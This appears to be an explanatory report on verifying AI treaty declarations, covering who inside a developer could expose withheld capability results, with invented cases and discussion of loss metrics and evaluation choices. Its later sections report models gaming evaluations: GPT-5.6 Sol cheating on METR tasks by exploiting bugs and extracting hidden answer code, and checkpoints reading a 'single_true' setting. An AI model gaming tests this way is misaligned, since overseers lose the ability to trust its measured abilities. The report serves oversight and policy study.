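# Researchers and evaluation staff as witnesses to concealed AI capability results

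## What would an AI treaty declaration say about a model, and what could it leave out?

In arms control, a declaration is a treaty party's statement to inspectors about the things the treaty limits, such as warships, missiles or chemical plants. A treaty on advanced AI would probably rely on declarations too. Developers, or the states that host them, would declare the computer chips they own, the training runs they carry out and perhaps what the resulting models can do. A verifier, which could be a state or another body, would then send inspectors to check whether the declarations were true and complete.

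Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but a model's abilities are harder to observe. The evidence for them consists of capability results, which are recorded findings about what a model can do, such as a test score or a report from people who tried to misuse it. These results exist in a company's files and in the memories of the employees who produced or read them. If a declaration misstated the results, those employees might be the best witnesses available. Their usefulness would depend first on what a declaration had to contain.

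### What two proposals would have parties declare

No treaty that requires declarations about AI models is in force. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of one, but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people.

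The draft treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations a computer performs. It forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires a report before any run above 10²² FLOP starts. The lower figure is small by industry standards. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips could reach it in about a week. The report must include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total operations. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body may ask for further documents and for checkpoints, saved versions of the model from particular points in its training.

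In a separate register, each state would list its clusters of AI chips within 120 days, with their location, type and quantity, and update the list at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues cite older treaties as precedent. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 supplied inventories of their capital ships, and parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities. The operators of AI clusters might also have to declare what work their chips were doing.

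The draft does not require declarations to include test scores. It lets the technical body test declared models itself, at its own facilities or at monitored data centers, so inspectors would see a developer's own results only if they asked for them. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path towards the full treaty. At an early stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, covering the "purpose and capabilities of each system". Scher and colleagues present this path as a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it.

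*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, focuses on how to verify an agreement and leaves its rules open. Under its framework, organisations would declare which large clusters they own and how they use them. The declaration of use would be very detailed, including the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the training code, and the data used in training and in operation. This material would go into secure hardware that both sides had examined, and inspectors would see only a small amount of output, such as a pass or a fail.

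Baker and colleagues cover only activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, while the draft treaty would cover many far smaller runs. The two proposals differ less on test results. One of the hypothetical rules that Baker and colleagues list would require developers to disclose their frontier models, the computing power used in training, "and/or evaluation results", but like the draft treaty, they mostly expect the verifier to run tests on the declared model.

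A negotiator might still want the developer's own results, because the developer has usually had the model for longer, knows which tools suit it and has the resources to make many attempts. If a treaty required these results, a party could break it with a "withheld result", meaning one it left out or misstated.

### Incorrect and incomplete declarations

Baker and colleagues built their framework on the distinction nuclear inspectors make between correct and complete declarations. A declaration is incorrect if something in it is false, and incomplete if it omits something the rules require. Baker and colleagues define completeness in terms of computing power, so a declaration is complete if it lists all of a party's large clusters and all the large jobs the party ran on them. They also allow for a party that declares everything truthfully but still breaks a rule, for example by training on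 data that contains prohibited biological sequences and openly listing that data.

The same distinction applies to capability results, but it is harder to use. Suppose a company declares a model called Heron under a treaty whose declarations cover the computing power used in training, certain test results and the model's purpose. The company declares 6 × 10²³ operations, a score of 22 out of 100 on a test of breaking into computer systems, and customer service as the purpose. The computing figure is true, but the company's own evaluators have recorded a score of 61, and its researchers use Heron mainly to write code for the next model.

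Inspectors have a fair chance of checking the computing power. An H100 performs at most about 989 × 10¹² operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI work. If 2,000 of them run for a week at half that speed, the total is:

2,000 chips × 604,800 seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations

Chip registers, power records and a partial repeat of the training could show whether the declared figure was plausible. A company that meant to deceive would therefore have good reason to report that figure accurately.

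The score is harder to judge, because the type of fault depends on how the rule is worded. Heron may have scored 22 in an early test with no special preparation. The 61 came later, after evaluators had given it better software tools and more computing time. This kind of effort, called elicitation, can change a result a great deal. If the treaty requires the highest recorded score, the declaration is incorrect. If it requires every score, the 22 is accurate but the declaration is incomplete. If it requires only a score, the company may have complied, though the inspectors are no better informed. An employee who knew about both tests could describe them accurately in each case, but the treaty's wording would determine whether that account was evidence of a violation.

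The stated purpose is plainly false, but monitoring the chips would do little to expose it, because answering customers and writing research code are both inference, which means running an existing model. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as AI research.

### The stages of making a model

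Heron's declaration draws on several stages of work, and different people carry them out.

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computing power. The model learns to predict a large body of data, much of it text. Pretraining researchers and engineers choose the data, design the model and keep the run going on the cluster. They also watch the model's loss, or log-perplexity, which is its average prediction error on data it was not trained on.

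Post-training turns the pretrained model into one that does particular tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training teams write the tasks, set the rewards and compare checkpoints to see which performs best. The draft treaty uses the term more broadly than companies do. It would count any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, and would limit that training to 10²³ operations.

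During evaluation, internal evaluators test the model's abilities and risks, while red-teamers try to make it do harmful or forbidden things. Managers read the results and decide how to respond. Staff can test any checkpoint, so evaluation can begin before training ends.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it. The company's researchers and engineers use the model, and infrastructure staff keep it running. This can happen months before the model is released, or even if it is never released.

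Release makes the model available to outsiders. Product, legal, policy and communications staff prepare the public version and the documents that go with it.

A pretraining engineer could honestly tell inspectors that the figure for Heron's computing power was right without knowing about the score of 61. A researcher who used Heron every day would know that the stated purpose was false but might never have seen a test report.

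### Who would know of a violation

Both proposals provide for whistleblowers and staff interviews, but Baker and colleagues come closest to saying which employees could expose a false declaration. To support these measures, they match three types of violation to the people who would have information about each. Their list, slightly shortened, follows.

| Type of violation | Some employees who would have information about it |
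|---|---|
| Non-compliant declarations of large-scale AI development or deployment | AI researchers and engineers who contribute to the declared activity; officials who deliberate on, order or coordinate the violation; researchers and engineers who circumvent technical checks |
| Undeclared large-scale uses of known clusters | AI researchers and engineers who contribute to the undeclared activity, or to a compliant activity altered to hide it; officials, as above; researchers and engineers who circumvent technical checks; staff who oversee or manage the cluster |
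| Undeclared large-scale computing power | AI researchers and engineers, as for undeclared uses; officials, as above; staff who circumvent other checks, for example by diverting chips; data-center construction and operations staff; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; staff who design and set up clusters; finance, procurement and legal staff |

"Officials" is a broad term here. It takes in senior executives and lower-level managers as well as people in government.

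Hidden hardware has the most potential witnesses, because people have to build the site, deliver the chips and pay the bills. Heron's false score and false purpose belong with the non-compliant declarations, which have the shortest list of potential witnesses. That list consists of the people who give the orders, those who tamper with any technical checks, and "AI researchers and engineers", which covers everyone else.

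That heading covers nearly all of a developer's technical staff, which for a large model means hundreds of people, including the engineer who cleaned the pretraining data and the red-teamer who wrote the report that the company left out. Baker and colleagues say that people in this group could notice if a company falsely declared its evaluations. That is true of the group as a whole, but it does not tell an inspector whom to interview. It also ignores compartmentalization, the restriction of information to named people who need it for their work, although they raise that problem elsewhere in the paper. They offer the list only as examples, and a finer division of the research staff matters less for their main concern, undeclared computing power. Inspectors looking for a withheld capability result need that finer division, because two engineers on the same model may have seen completely different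 things.

### Why a test result is harder to check than a data center

A large data center is difficult to conceal. Scher and colleagues expect that sites with more than 100,000 H100s, or equivalent chips, would be detectable from their size and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth as large. At 700 watts per chip, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Baker and colleagues write that chips and electricity have a relatively large physical footprint, while data and algorithms have a small one. They do not list test results, but a score and a short report take up less space than data or algorithms.

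Inspectors could try to measure the ability again instead of relying on the report. This is partly possible with a public product, because anyone can put questions to it. Baker and colleagues give three reasons why it would not be enough. Tests of public products miss uses that are not public. A dishonest developer might recognise the inspectors by their questions or internet addresses and arrange for misleading answers. Inspectors also cannot tell from a model's behaviour how the developer trained it. The first reason is enough on its own where a company uses a model only internally, since outsiders then have nothing to test. The company might also release a weaker version of Heron and keep the stronger checkpoint for its own researchers.

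A treaty could also give inspectors access to the internal model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three difficulties. Inspectors must be sure they are testing the right model, the procedure must protect both sides' secrets, and the tests must be good enough to bring out what the model can do. Secure areas on a chip, which run only code that both sides have approved, could help with the first two. Inspectors would confirm that the model in the secure area was identical to the one in training or in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and they consider the science of evaluation to be at an early stage.

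The comparison also works only if inspectors know where the model is in use. Scher and Thiergart consider inference difficult to monitor because inspectors would have to know about every running copy. A company that ran Heron for a few dozen researchers might need only a small share of its chips. Baker and colleagues warn that the power use of small deployments could fall within the margin of error of power sensors. They also doubt that staff would be a reliable check on such deployments, because so few people are needed to run them.

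Inspectors could not determine whether the company withheld a result just by testing Heron themselves. If they obtained a score of 58, they would know that the declared 22 was far too low as a measure of the model's ability, but not whether the company had known this, since the inspectors might have been better at elicitation. A score of 25 would not rule out concealment, because the inspectors might have been worse at elicitation. To show that the company withheld a result, they would need evidence that the result existed when the company made its declaration, from the company's records or from somebody who had seen it.

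## What do pretraining and post-training staff know about a training run?

The staff who train a model could expose a false declaration because they may know how capable the model is or what the company wants it for. A pretraining lead can often tell early that a model will be unusually strong, but may not know how the company plans to use it. Someone who writes tasks for post-training knows what the model is being trained to do, but may see only a small part of what it can do.

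Companies publish little about how they divide this work, so an inspector would have to use what each job requires to infer what the person doing it saw. At a small developer, one person might do several of these jobs.

### How staff calculate loss

The pretraining lead's main evidence about capability is the model's loss. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pretraining teaches a model to predict each token from the ones before it. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in the test data, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

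L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens in the test data, xᵢ is the token at position i, and p is the probability that the model gave to that token after reading the earlier ones. L is the average cross-entropy per token, which researchers also call the loss or the log-perplexity. Perplexity is its exponential:

Perplexity = e^L

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is their average, about 0.77, which gives a perplexity of about 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

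Staff keep the test data out of training so that the model cannot do well just by memorising it. They can measure the model's loss on this data repeatedly throughout the run. Developers also commonly train a series of smaller models first and use their losses to predict the large model's loss. A pretraining lead may therefore have a good estimate of the final loss before the large run starts.

### What a pretraining lead could tell inspectors

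Companies do not usually publish these numbers, which *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (Hindustan Times, 2026) described as closely guarded trade secrets. But in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* with a plot of the company's losses since GPT-3.5. He linked several points on the plot to abilities that appeared at about the same time. The perplexities below are calculated from his losses using the formula above.

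| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | about 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | about 2.48 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in written steps |
| Later models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A more recent model | about 0.76 | about 2.14 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |

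OpenAI measured these losses on its own internal code. Pachocki chose that test because the company now relies on it most to judge its pretraining. The losses can't be compared directly with losses on other data. A model with a loss of 0.80 on OpenAI's code might have a much higher loss on newspaper articles, and another company's model with a loss of 0.80 on different data could be weaker or stronger than OpenAI's.

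Loss is more informative within one company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool and writes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. So senior scientists at two rival companies treat a falling loss as a sign of a stronger model.

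Neither treats it as a guide to particular skills. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between losses of about 0.70 and 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. His plot covers only one company's models. The later models had newer post-training as well as lower losses, so the plot cannot separate the effects of the two.

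Suppose the company that made Heron, the invented model with a declared score of 22 and a withheld score of 61, also says that Heron is about as capable as its previous model. That model had a loss of 0.91 on the company's usual test data. Heron passes 0.80 partway through pretraining and finishes at 0.77. The pretraining lead would know that the company's description was probably too modest, perhaps before any evaluator had tested Heron. She could truthfully give inspectors the losses and their dates, identify the test data, and say how strong a model she had expected. She could not say whether Heron would be good at breaking into computer systems, and she would not know about the score of 61 unless somebody had told her.

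Her team might also measure loss separately on code, mathematics and ordinary prose, which would probably give her only a rough idea of where Heron had improved. Vladimir Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. Their losses on these three categories correlated strongly, though losses on the individual data sets within them correlated less consistently. A low loss on code would suggest that Heron was a strong model in general, but would be much weaker evidence of how well it handled any particular use of code.

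### What loss misses

A pretraining lead could also see little change in loss and wrongly conclude that the company's models had hardly improved. On OpenAI's plot, GPT-5.2 lies close to GPT-4, although it was released almost three years later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5.2 scores 153.8, a difference of 28 points. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 28 points is about two years of progress, which an inspector who knew only the two losses would have missed.

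Post-training probably accounts for much of the difference. GPT-5.2 is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. Epoch AI found that the best index score began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, around the time leading companies turned to reasoning models and did more reinforcement learning, though the timing does not prove the cause. OpenAI has also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, since GPT-4, so the two losses are not strictly comparable unless the plot corrects for this.

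Ivanov did correct for tokenizers, and found a similar pattern in 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear function to predict each model's index score from its loss after pretraining and its release date. For models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group, whose loss was also falling, improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress did not show up in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. If something similar is true of them, a pretraining lead who moved to another project would soon have an outdated idea of what her model could do.

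The post-training lead sees the rest of the gain as it happens. During reinforcement learning, the training software records how often the model succeeds at each task. If a model's success rate on difficult programming tasks rises from 8% to 55% in three weeks, the new rate is a capability result, even if no evaluator has run a formal test. A treaty would have to specify whether developers must declare such figures. If it required them to, the post-training lead could tell inspectors what the tasks were, which checkpoints the team compared, and how the success rate changed between them.

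The post-training lead would have to be careful in interpreting the success rate. It can rise without any real improvement if the model learns to exploit a mistake in the software that marks its answers. A model can also become good at familiar tasks and remain poor at new ones. The lead also might not know how the model performed with other tools. Raschka writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it reach that knowledge, and the harness, the software that connects the model to tools and manages its work, lets it apply the knowledge. If another team later built a better harness, the lead's honest estimate of the model's ability could be too low.

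### Loss as the basis of a treaty limit

Pachocki published OpenAI's training losses partly to argue for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One milestone he suggests is a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought. The news site PYMNTS noted that he did not set a first limit or a date. If a treaty adopted the idea, developers would have to declare their training losses, and pretraining staff would be the obvious people to ask about them.

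Pachocki himself lists four problems with the measure, including that companies train on different mixtures of data and use different test sets. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that different tokenizers also make companies harder to compare. Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Anthropic's models therefore have a lower loss per token and would look closer to any fixed limit.

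A calculation shows why this need not be fatal. Imagine that two companies test their models on the same file of 6,000 bytes. One company's tokenizer splits it into 1,300 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.80. The other's splits it into 1,600 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.65. The total loss over the file is the same:

1,300 × 0.80 = 1,600 × 0.65 = 1,040

The models predict the file equally well, although one appears to be far ahead. Inspectors could avoid the problem by dividing the total by the length of the file:

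Bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models come out at about 0.25 bits per byte. According to Manheim, OpenAI staff quickly replied that the adjustment was not hard and that they were not making a specific proposal. Pachocki answers that developers who aim for transparency can find ways to compare their models. Microsoft soon gave an example by reporting a loss of 0.819 for one of its models on OpenAI's test data, using OpenAI's tokenizer. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also expect that a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. Even then, different training data would complicate the comparison, since a company that trained mostly on code would do better on a test made of code.

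Loss also does not correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki replies that loss matters because progress on it should bring entirely new capabilities. This is a reasonable argument for watching loss, but it would not help an inspector decide whether a declaration had left out a dangerous ability.

Pachocki's third problem, which GPT-5.2 illustrates, is that loss does not measure gains made outside pretraining. He offers no separate solution, though his limits would also include "other measurements". Ivanov estimates that if his results also hold for closed models, a limit on loss alone could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that companies could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. They still support a limit on loss as one part of a larger set of rules. Kaplan also thinks a limit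 on loss has drawbacks, which a complete system would have to reduce.

The last of the four problems is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Text is never perfectly predictable, so the minimum is above zero. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that the minimum on OpenAI's code were 0.60. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the avoidable part of the loss would have fallen from 0.39 to 0.31, or by about a fifth. A later fall in total loss from 0.80 to 0.76 would be only half as large, but would also remove a fifth of the avoidable loss. A treaty would therefore need precise figures, since 0.80 and 0.76 both round to 0.8 at one decimal place.

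A company could also raise its model's loss on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some tokens in the test data, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. They expect inspectors to notice anything so crude, but not necessarily subtler versions. To catch those, auditors would have to read the pretraining algorithms and data sets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Manheim nevertheless thinks that a pretrained model's loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures.

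Pretraining staff could also testify about manipulation, because someone would have to change the data, the tokenizer or the training objective, and colleagues might ask why the company wanted a change that made its own measurements worse. Their evidence would not always be conclusive. Larsen and colleagues note that a company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once, and that it could be unclear whether this was cheating. An engineer could describe such a change accurately and believe there was a good technical reason for it.

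Pretraining researchers would also know about improvements the company had discovered but not yet used. Under a limit on loss, a company could keep looking for better training methods and store them until the limit ended or it decided to break the rule. Larsen and colleagues worry that the company could then catch up very quickly. A declaration that covered only completed runs and existing models would omit the stored methods.

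### Where a run's purpose shows

Pretraining staff usually know much less than post-training staff about what a run is for. In Pachocki's simplified description, a developer trains a model on a large unstructured data set and then uses prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to bring out particular abilities in different contexts. The same pretrained model can become a chatbot, a coding assistant or a tool for attacking computer networks, and the company may not choose among them until pretraining is over. If a pretraining lead told inspectors that her team had just been trying to make the best model it could, she might be telling the whole truth.

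The data-mixture staff know slightly more. They decide which sources the model learns from and in what proportions, mostly before the run begins. Many developers also give more weight to selected data towards the end of pretraining, when the company's priorities may be clearer. These staff could tell inspectors what they included and filtered out, and whether anyone told them to keep material they would normally remove. They often compare mixtures by training small models, so they might know which mixture gave the lowest loss without knowing what the large model could do.

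The data mixture is seldom good evidence of a model's purpose, because the same data can serve several purposes. Raschka mentions deciding how much code to include as an ordinary part of pretraining work. A large share of code would suit either a coding assistant or a cyber weapon. Highly specialised data would be more revealing, such as a large collection of biological sequences used to train a model that the company had described as a writing tool.

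Post-training staff have to be more specific than pretraining staff about what they want. A reinforcement-learning task has a goal, a setting in which the model can act, and a rule for deciding whether it succeeded. The people who build these tasks write the rule in enough detail for a computer to apply it, and often revise it after watching the model's attempts. A builder could therefore tell inspectors what the model practised and what earned it a reward. Some developers buy tasks from outside firms, whose employees would know what the developer had ordered but perhaps not why.

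The post-training lead sees how the tasks fit together, and knows what share of the training each type received, which scores the team was trying to reach, and which checkpoint it chose as the best. The proportions matter because a single task may have an innocent explanation. Chemistry problems might make up 2% of a general-purpose model's training, but if they made up 60%, and the team chose the final checkpoint by its chemistry score, the lead could hardly believe that the company was making a general-purpose model.

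Executives who approve a run learn about its purpose first, because a team that wants thousands of chips for several months has to explain why it needs them. Before training starts, the executives may see a budget, a schedule, a list of intended users and the scores that would justify the cost. They may then receive summaries at important stages. They could testify to why they approved the run and whether they knew that the declaration gave a different reason. Many of them could only repeat what was in the summaries about the model's capability. A senior scientist, such as Pachocki, might know the losses and the plans for the model equally well.

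### A coding assistant trained for cyber attack

Suppose a company declares a training run called Osprey and says its purpose is to build a coding assistant. The executives actually want a model that can break into computer networks, and they have told only some of the staff.

Osprey's pretraining might look the same as that of a real coding assistant. The pretraining lead sees a low loss and a lot of code. The data-mixture staff notice many public reports about security flaws, but a coding assistant also needs these to write safe programs. Both could tell inspectors in good faith that the declaration seemed accurate.

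Post-training is different, because the team has to reward what the executives really want.

| | A coding assistant, as declared | Osprey, as trained |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Write, repair and explain programs | Mostly, break into practice networks |
| Reward | The program works and passes its tests | The model gains access, and loses points if the network's defences detect it |
| Target score | Share of programming tasks solved | Share of practice networks breached |

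The people who built the network tasks would know that the declared purpose was at best incomplete. The company might tell them it wanted to help customers find weaknesses in their own systems, and some security firms do need software that can imitate an attacker. The builders could not disprove that explanation from the tasks alone, but they could describe the reward for avoiding detection, which has no obvious use in a coding assistant. The post-training lead could add that these tasks made up most of the training, and the executives would know who would use the model.

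Inspectors could not settle the matter by testing Osprey's skills. Pachocki reports that strong cybersecurity abilities emerged in OpenAI's models as their losses fell below 0.8. If Osprey proved good at attacking networks, the company could say that the ability came from general pretraining, which might even be true of another model. The company would find evidence about the training tasks and rewards much harder to explain away.

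The company would also need to deceive inspectors about its files, since the draft treaty and the RAND framework would both require it to declare its training code and data. It might submit a false task set containing only programming exercises. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial repeat of the training as an open research problem. Someone who had built the network tasks could immediately see that her work was missing from the false set and say so. A colleague who had written only programming exercises would recognise his own tasks and might honestly tell the inspectors that nothing was wrong.

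## What do internal evaluators and red-teamers know about a model's capabilities?

Training staff can often tell that a model will be strong, but internal evaluators measure what it can do. Evaluators also know how they obtained each score, which inspectors could not work out from the number alone. In the invented case of Heron, an evaluator could explain why the declared score was 22 and the withheld score was 61. She would know only about the versions she received and the tests she ran, so she might underestimate a model without meaning to mislead anyone.

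### How a company tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it, for example by attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. Companies describe some of these tests in system cards, which they publish with new models to document testing and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's most capable release as of September 2026 and shows how many choices evaluators make before they have a score.

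Internal evaluators and red-teamers first choose which version of the model to test. It might be a checkpoint from partway through training, the version customers will use, or a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. The helpful-only version does not always score higher than the ordinary one. When OpenAI tested how well Astra could predict the effects of mutations on a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test about how coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, at 0.45 against 0.42.

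Evaluators then decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Companies add classifiers to their public models, which are programs that look for and block dangerous requests or answers. Testing with the classifiers on measures what a customer could get from the product, while testing with them off comes closer to measuring what the model can do. Under most treaties, the model's own capabilities would matter more, because a company can remove its classifiers.

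Evaluators also choose how much help and time to give the model. In one test, OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and use them to break in. They gave it the browser's source code, standard security tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (other AI agents that work on parts of the task). The experts supervised the work but could not offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, so the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped the test after one day. They then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

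The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in four attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ ≈ 0.76

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts. A company could report either figure. OpenAI measured both single-attempt and four-attempt success in a test of reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges when given four attempts at each.

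Scoring also requires judgement, even on a multiple-choice test. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 correct answers, and refused or avoided many questions. When OpenAI counted these as correct, to estimate the most the model might know, the score rose to 90%, or 54 answers, which implies that Astra declined about 16 questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, so its method would give a third result.

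| Treatment of the 16 declined questions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38 ÷ 60 | 63.3% |
| Leave them out | 38 ÷ 44 | 86.4% |
| Count them as correct | 54 ÷ 60 | 90.0% |

OpenAI's threshold for this test was 80%, the score experts would get if their most common answer to each question were counted. Astra scored well below that under the first scoring rule and above it under the other two. OpenAI published both its figures and treated the threshold as crossed.

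Finally, the company compares the results with the thresholds in its safety policy. OpenAI's policy has a High level and a more serious Critical level. Astra passed the thresholds on three of the four biology tests for the High level, and OpenAI treated it as High. It passed none of the four current tests for the Critical level. OpenAI writes that some of those thresholds were difficult to set and that it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. In cybersecurity, the company relied heavily on its own experts' work. It concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level after the browser attack and a similar success against an operating system.

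An evaluator could tell inspectors what a model scored and which threshold the company applied. But she might not know why managers chose that threshold or whether they considered a lower one.

### Who sees the raw results

Evaluators can read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did during a test. These often change how a score should be interpreted, because they show problems that the score doesn't. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects the result is too high. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was working on, then remembered a different published flaw and used that. In another test, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target without being told how many there were. Transcripts showed that some earlier checkpoints had worked out that there was only one, because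 a setting in the test software contained the words "single_true".

Red-teamers may have evidence of a model's capabilities that is never recorded as a score. They know which methods got past the model's refusals and how useful its answers were. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could also see the model's chain of thought and the company's unpublished safeguard policies. If a red-teamer got a model to design a working attack, the transcript would also be a capability result.

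Managers and advisers usually depend on summaries. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards is a shortened version of an internal report, which informed the company's Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision to release the model. OpenAI says it left out details that could help attackers. A member of the advisory group could tell inspectors if a declaration contradicted the internal report. It would be harder for her to tell them if the report had omitted a test, because someone else would have to have told her about it. The evaluator who ran the test would know about the omission if they had also seen the report.

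Some evidence about a model comes from the staff who use it. A company that wanted to know whether a model could do AI research might ask its own researchers whether it could replace a junior colleague. Each researcher could tell inspectors how he had answered, but perhaps only the person who organised the survey would know the total. Small surveys are also weak evidence. If 14% of the whole research staff would have said yes, there would still be about a 5% chance that 20 randomly chosen researchers all said no (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The company could then truthfully declare that no surveyed researcher considered the model good enough, even though several of their colleagues might disagree.

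### How a true score can mislead

A company could mislead inspectors without inventing a number. Suppose Heron's evaluators ran the same test of breaking into computer systems three times.

| Date | Version of Heron | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Early checkpoint | Basic tools, little computing time | 22 |
| May | Final checkpoint | Basic tools, little computing time | 35 |
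| June | Final checkpoint | Better tools, much more computing time | 61 |

The simplest deception would be to declare the first two scores and leave out the third. The evaluator who ran the June test would notice the omission immediately, and so would a manager who had read her results. An evaluator who had left the project in May would think the declaration was complete.

The company could instead declare the 22 as Heron's score without mentioning that it came from an early checkpoint. The post-training lead would be a good witness because he chose the final checkpoint and would know how much the model had improved since March. He might recognise the problem from the test date, even without knowing the later scores.

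If the treaty required a score for the final checkpoint, the company could declare the 35, which is accurate but comes from a test with weak elicitation. The engineers who built the better tools would know that the evaluators could have used them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing power changes both its measured capability and how fast AI appears to be progressing. A treaty that did not specify the tools and computing time would make it easy for companies to choose a low score.

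A more careful company might cancel the June test. There would be no score of 61 to withhold, and the evaluators could truthfully say that 35 was the highest they had seen. They could still report that they had asked for better tools and that a manager had refused. This would violate the treaty only if the treaty required a serious attempt at elicitation, rather than just the disclosure of existing results.

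The company could also pick a favourable scoring rule, as the biology test shows. The analyst who calculated the score would be the obvious witness, since she would know which other rules the team had tried. A red-teamer who had read only a few transcripts might know that the model was dangerous but not how the team had calculated its percentage score.

A wrong score can also be an honest mistake. OpenAI published Astra's system card on September 3, 2026, and revised several of its health scores on September 22 because the evaluators had set up the tests incorrectly. Under a treaty, evaluators could help inspectors distinguish such a mistake from a lie by saying when they discovered it and whom they told.

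### Three scores from one test of GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can matter. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published it in June 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete half the time.

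GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

Cheating makes the time horizon hard to calculate. In a simplified example, a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three properly, passes four by cheating and fails three.

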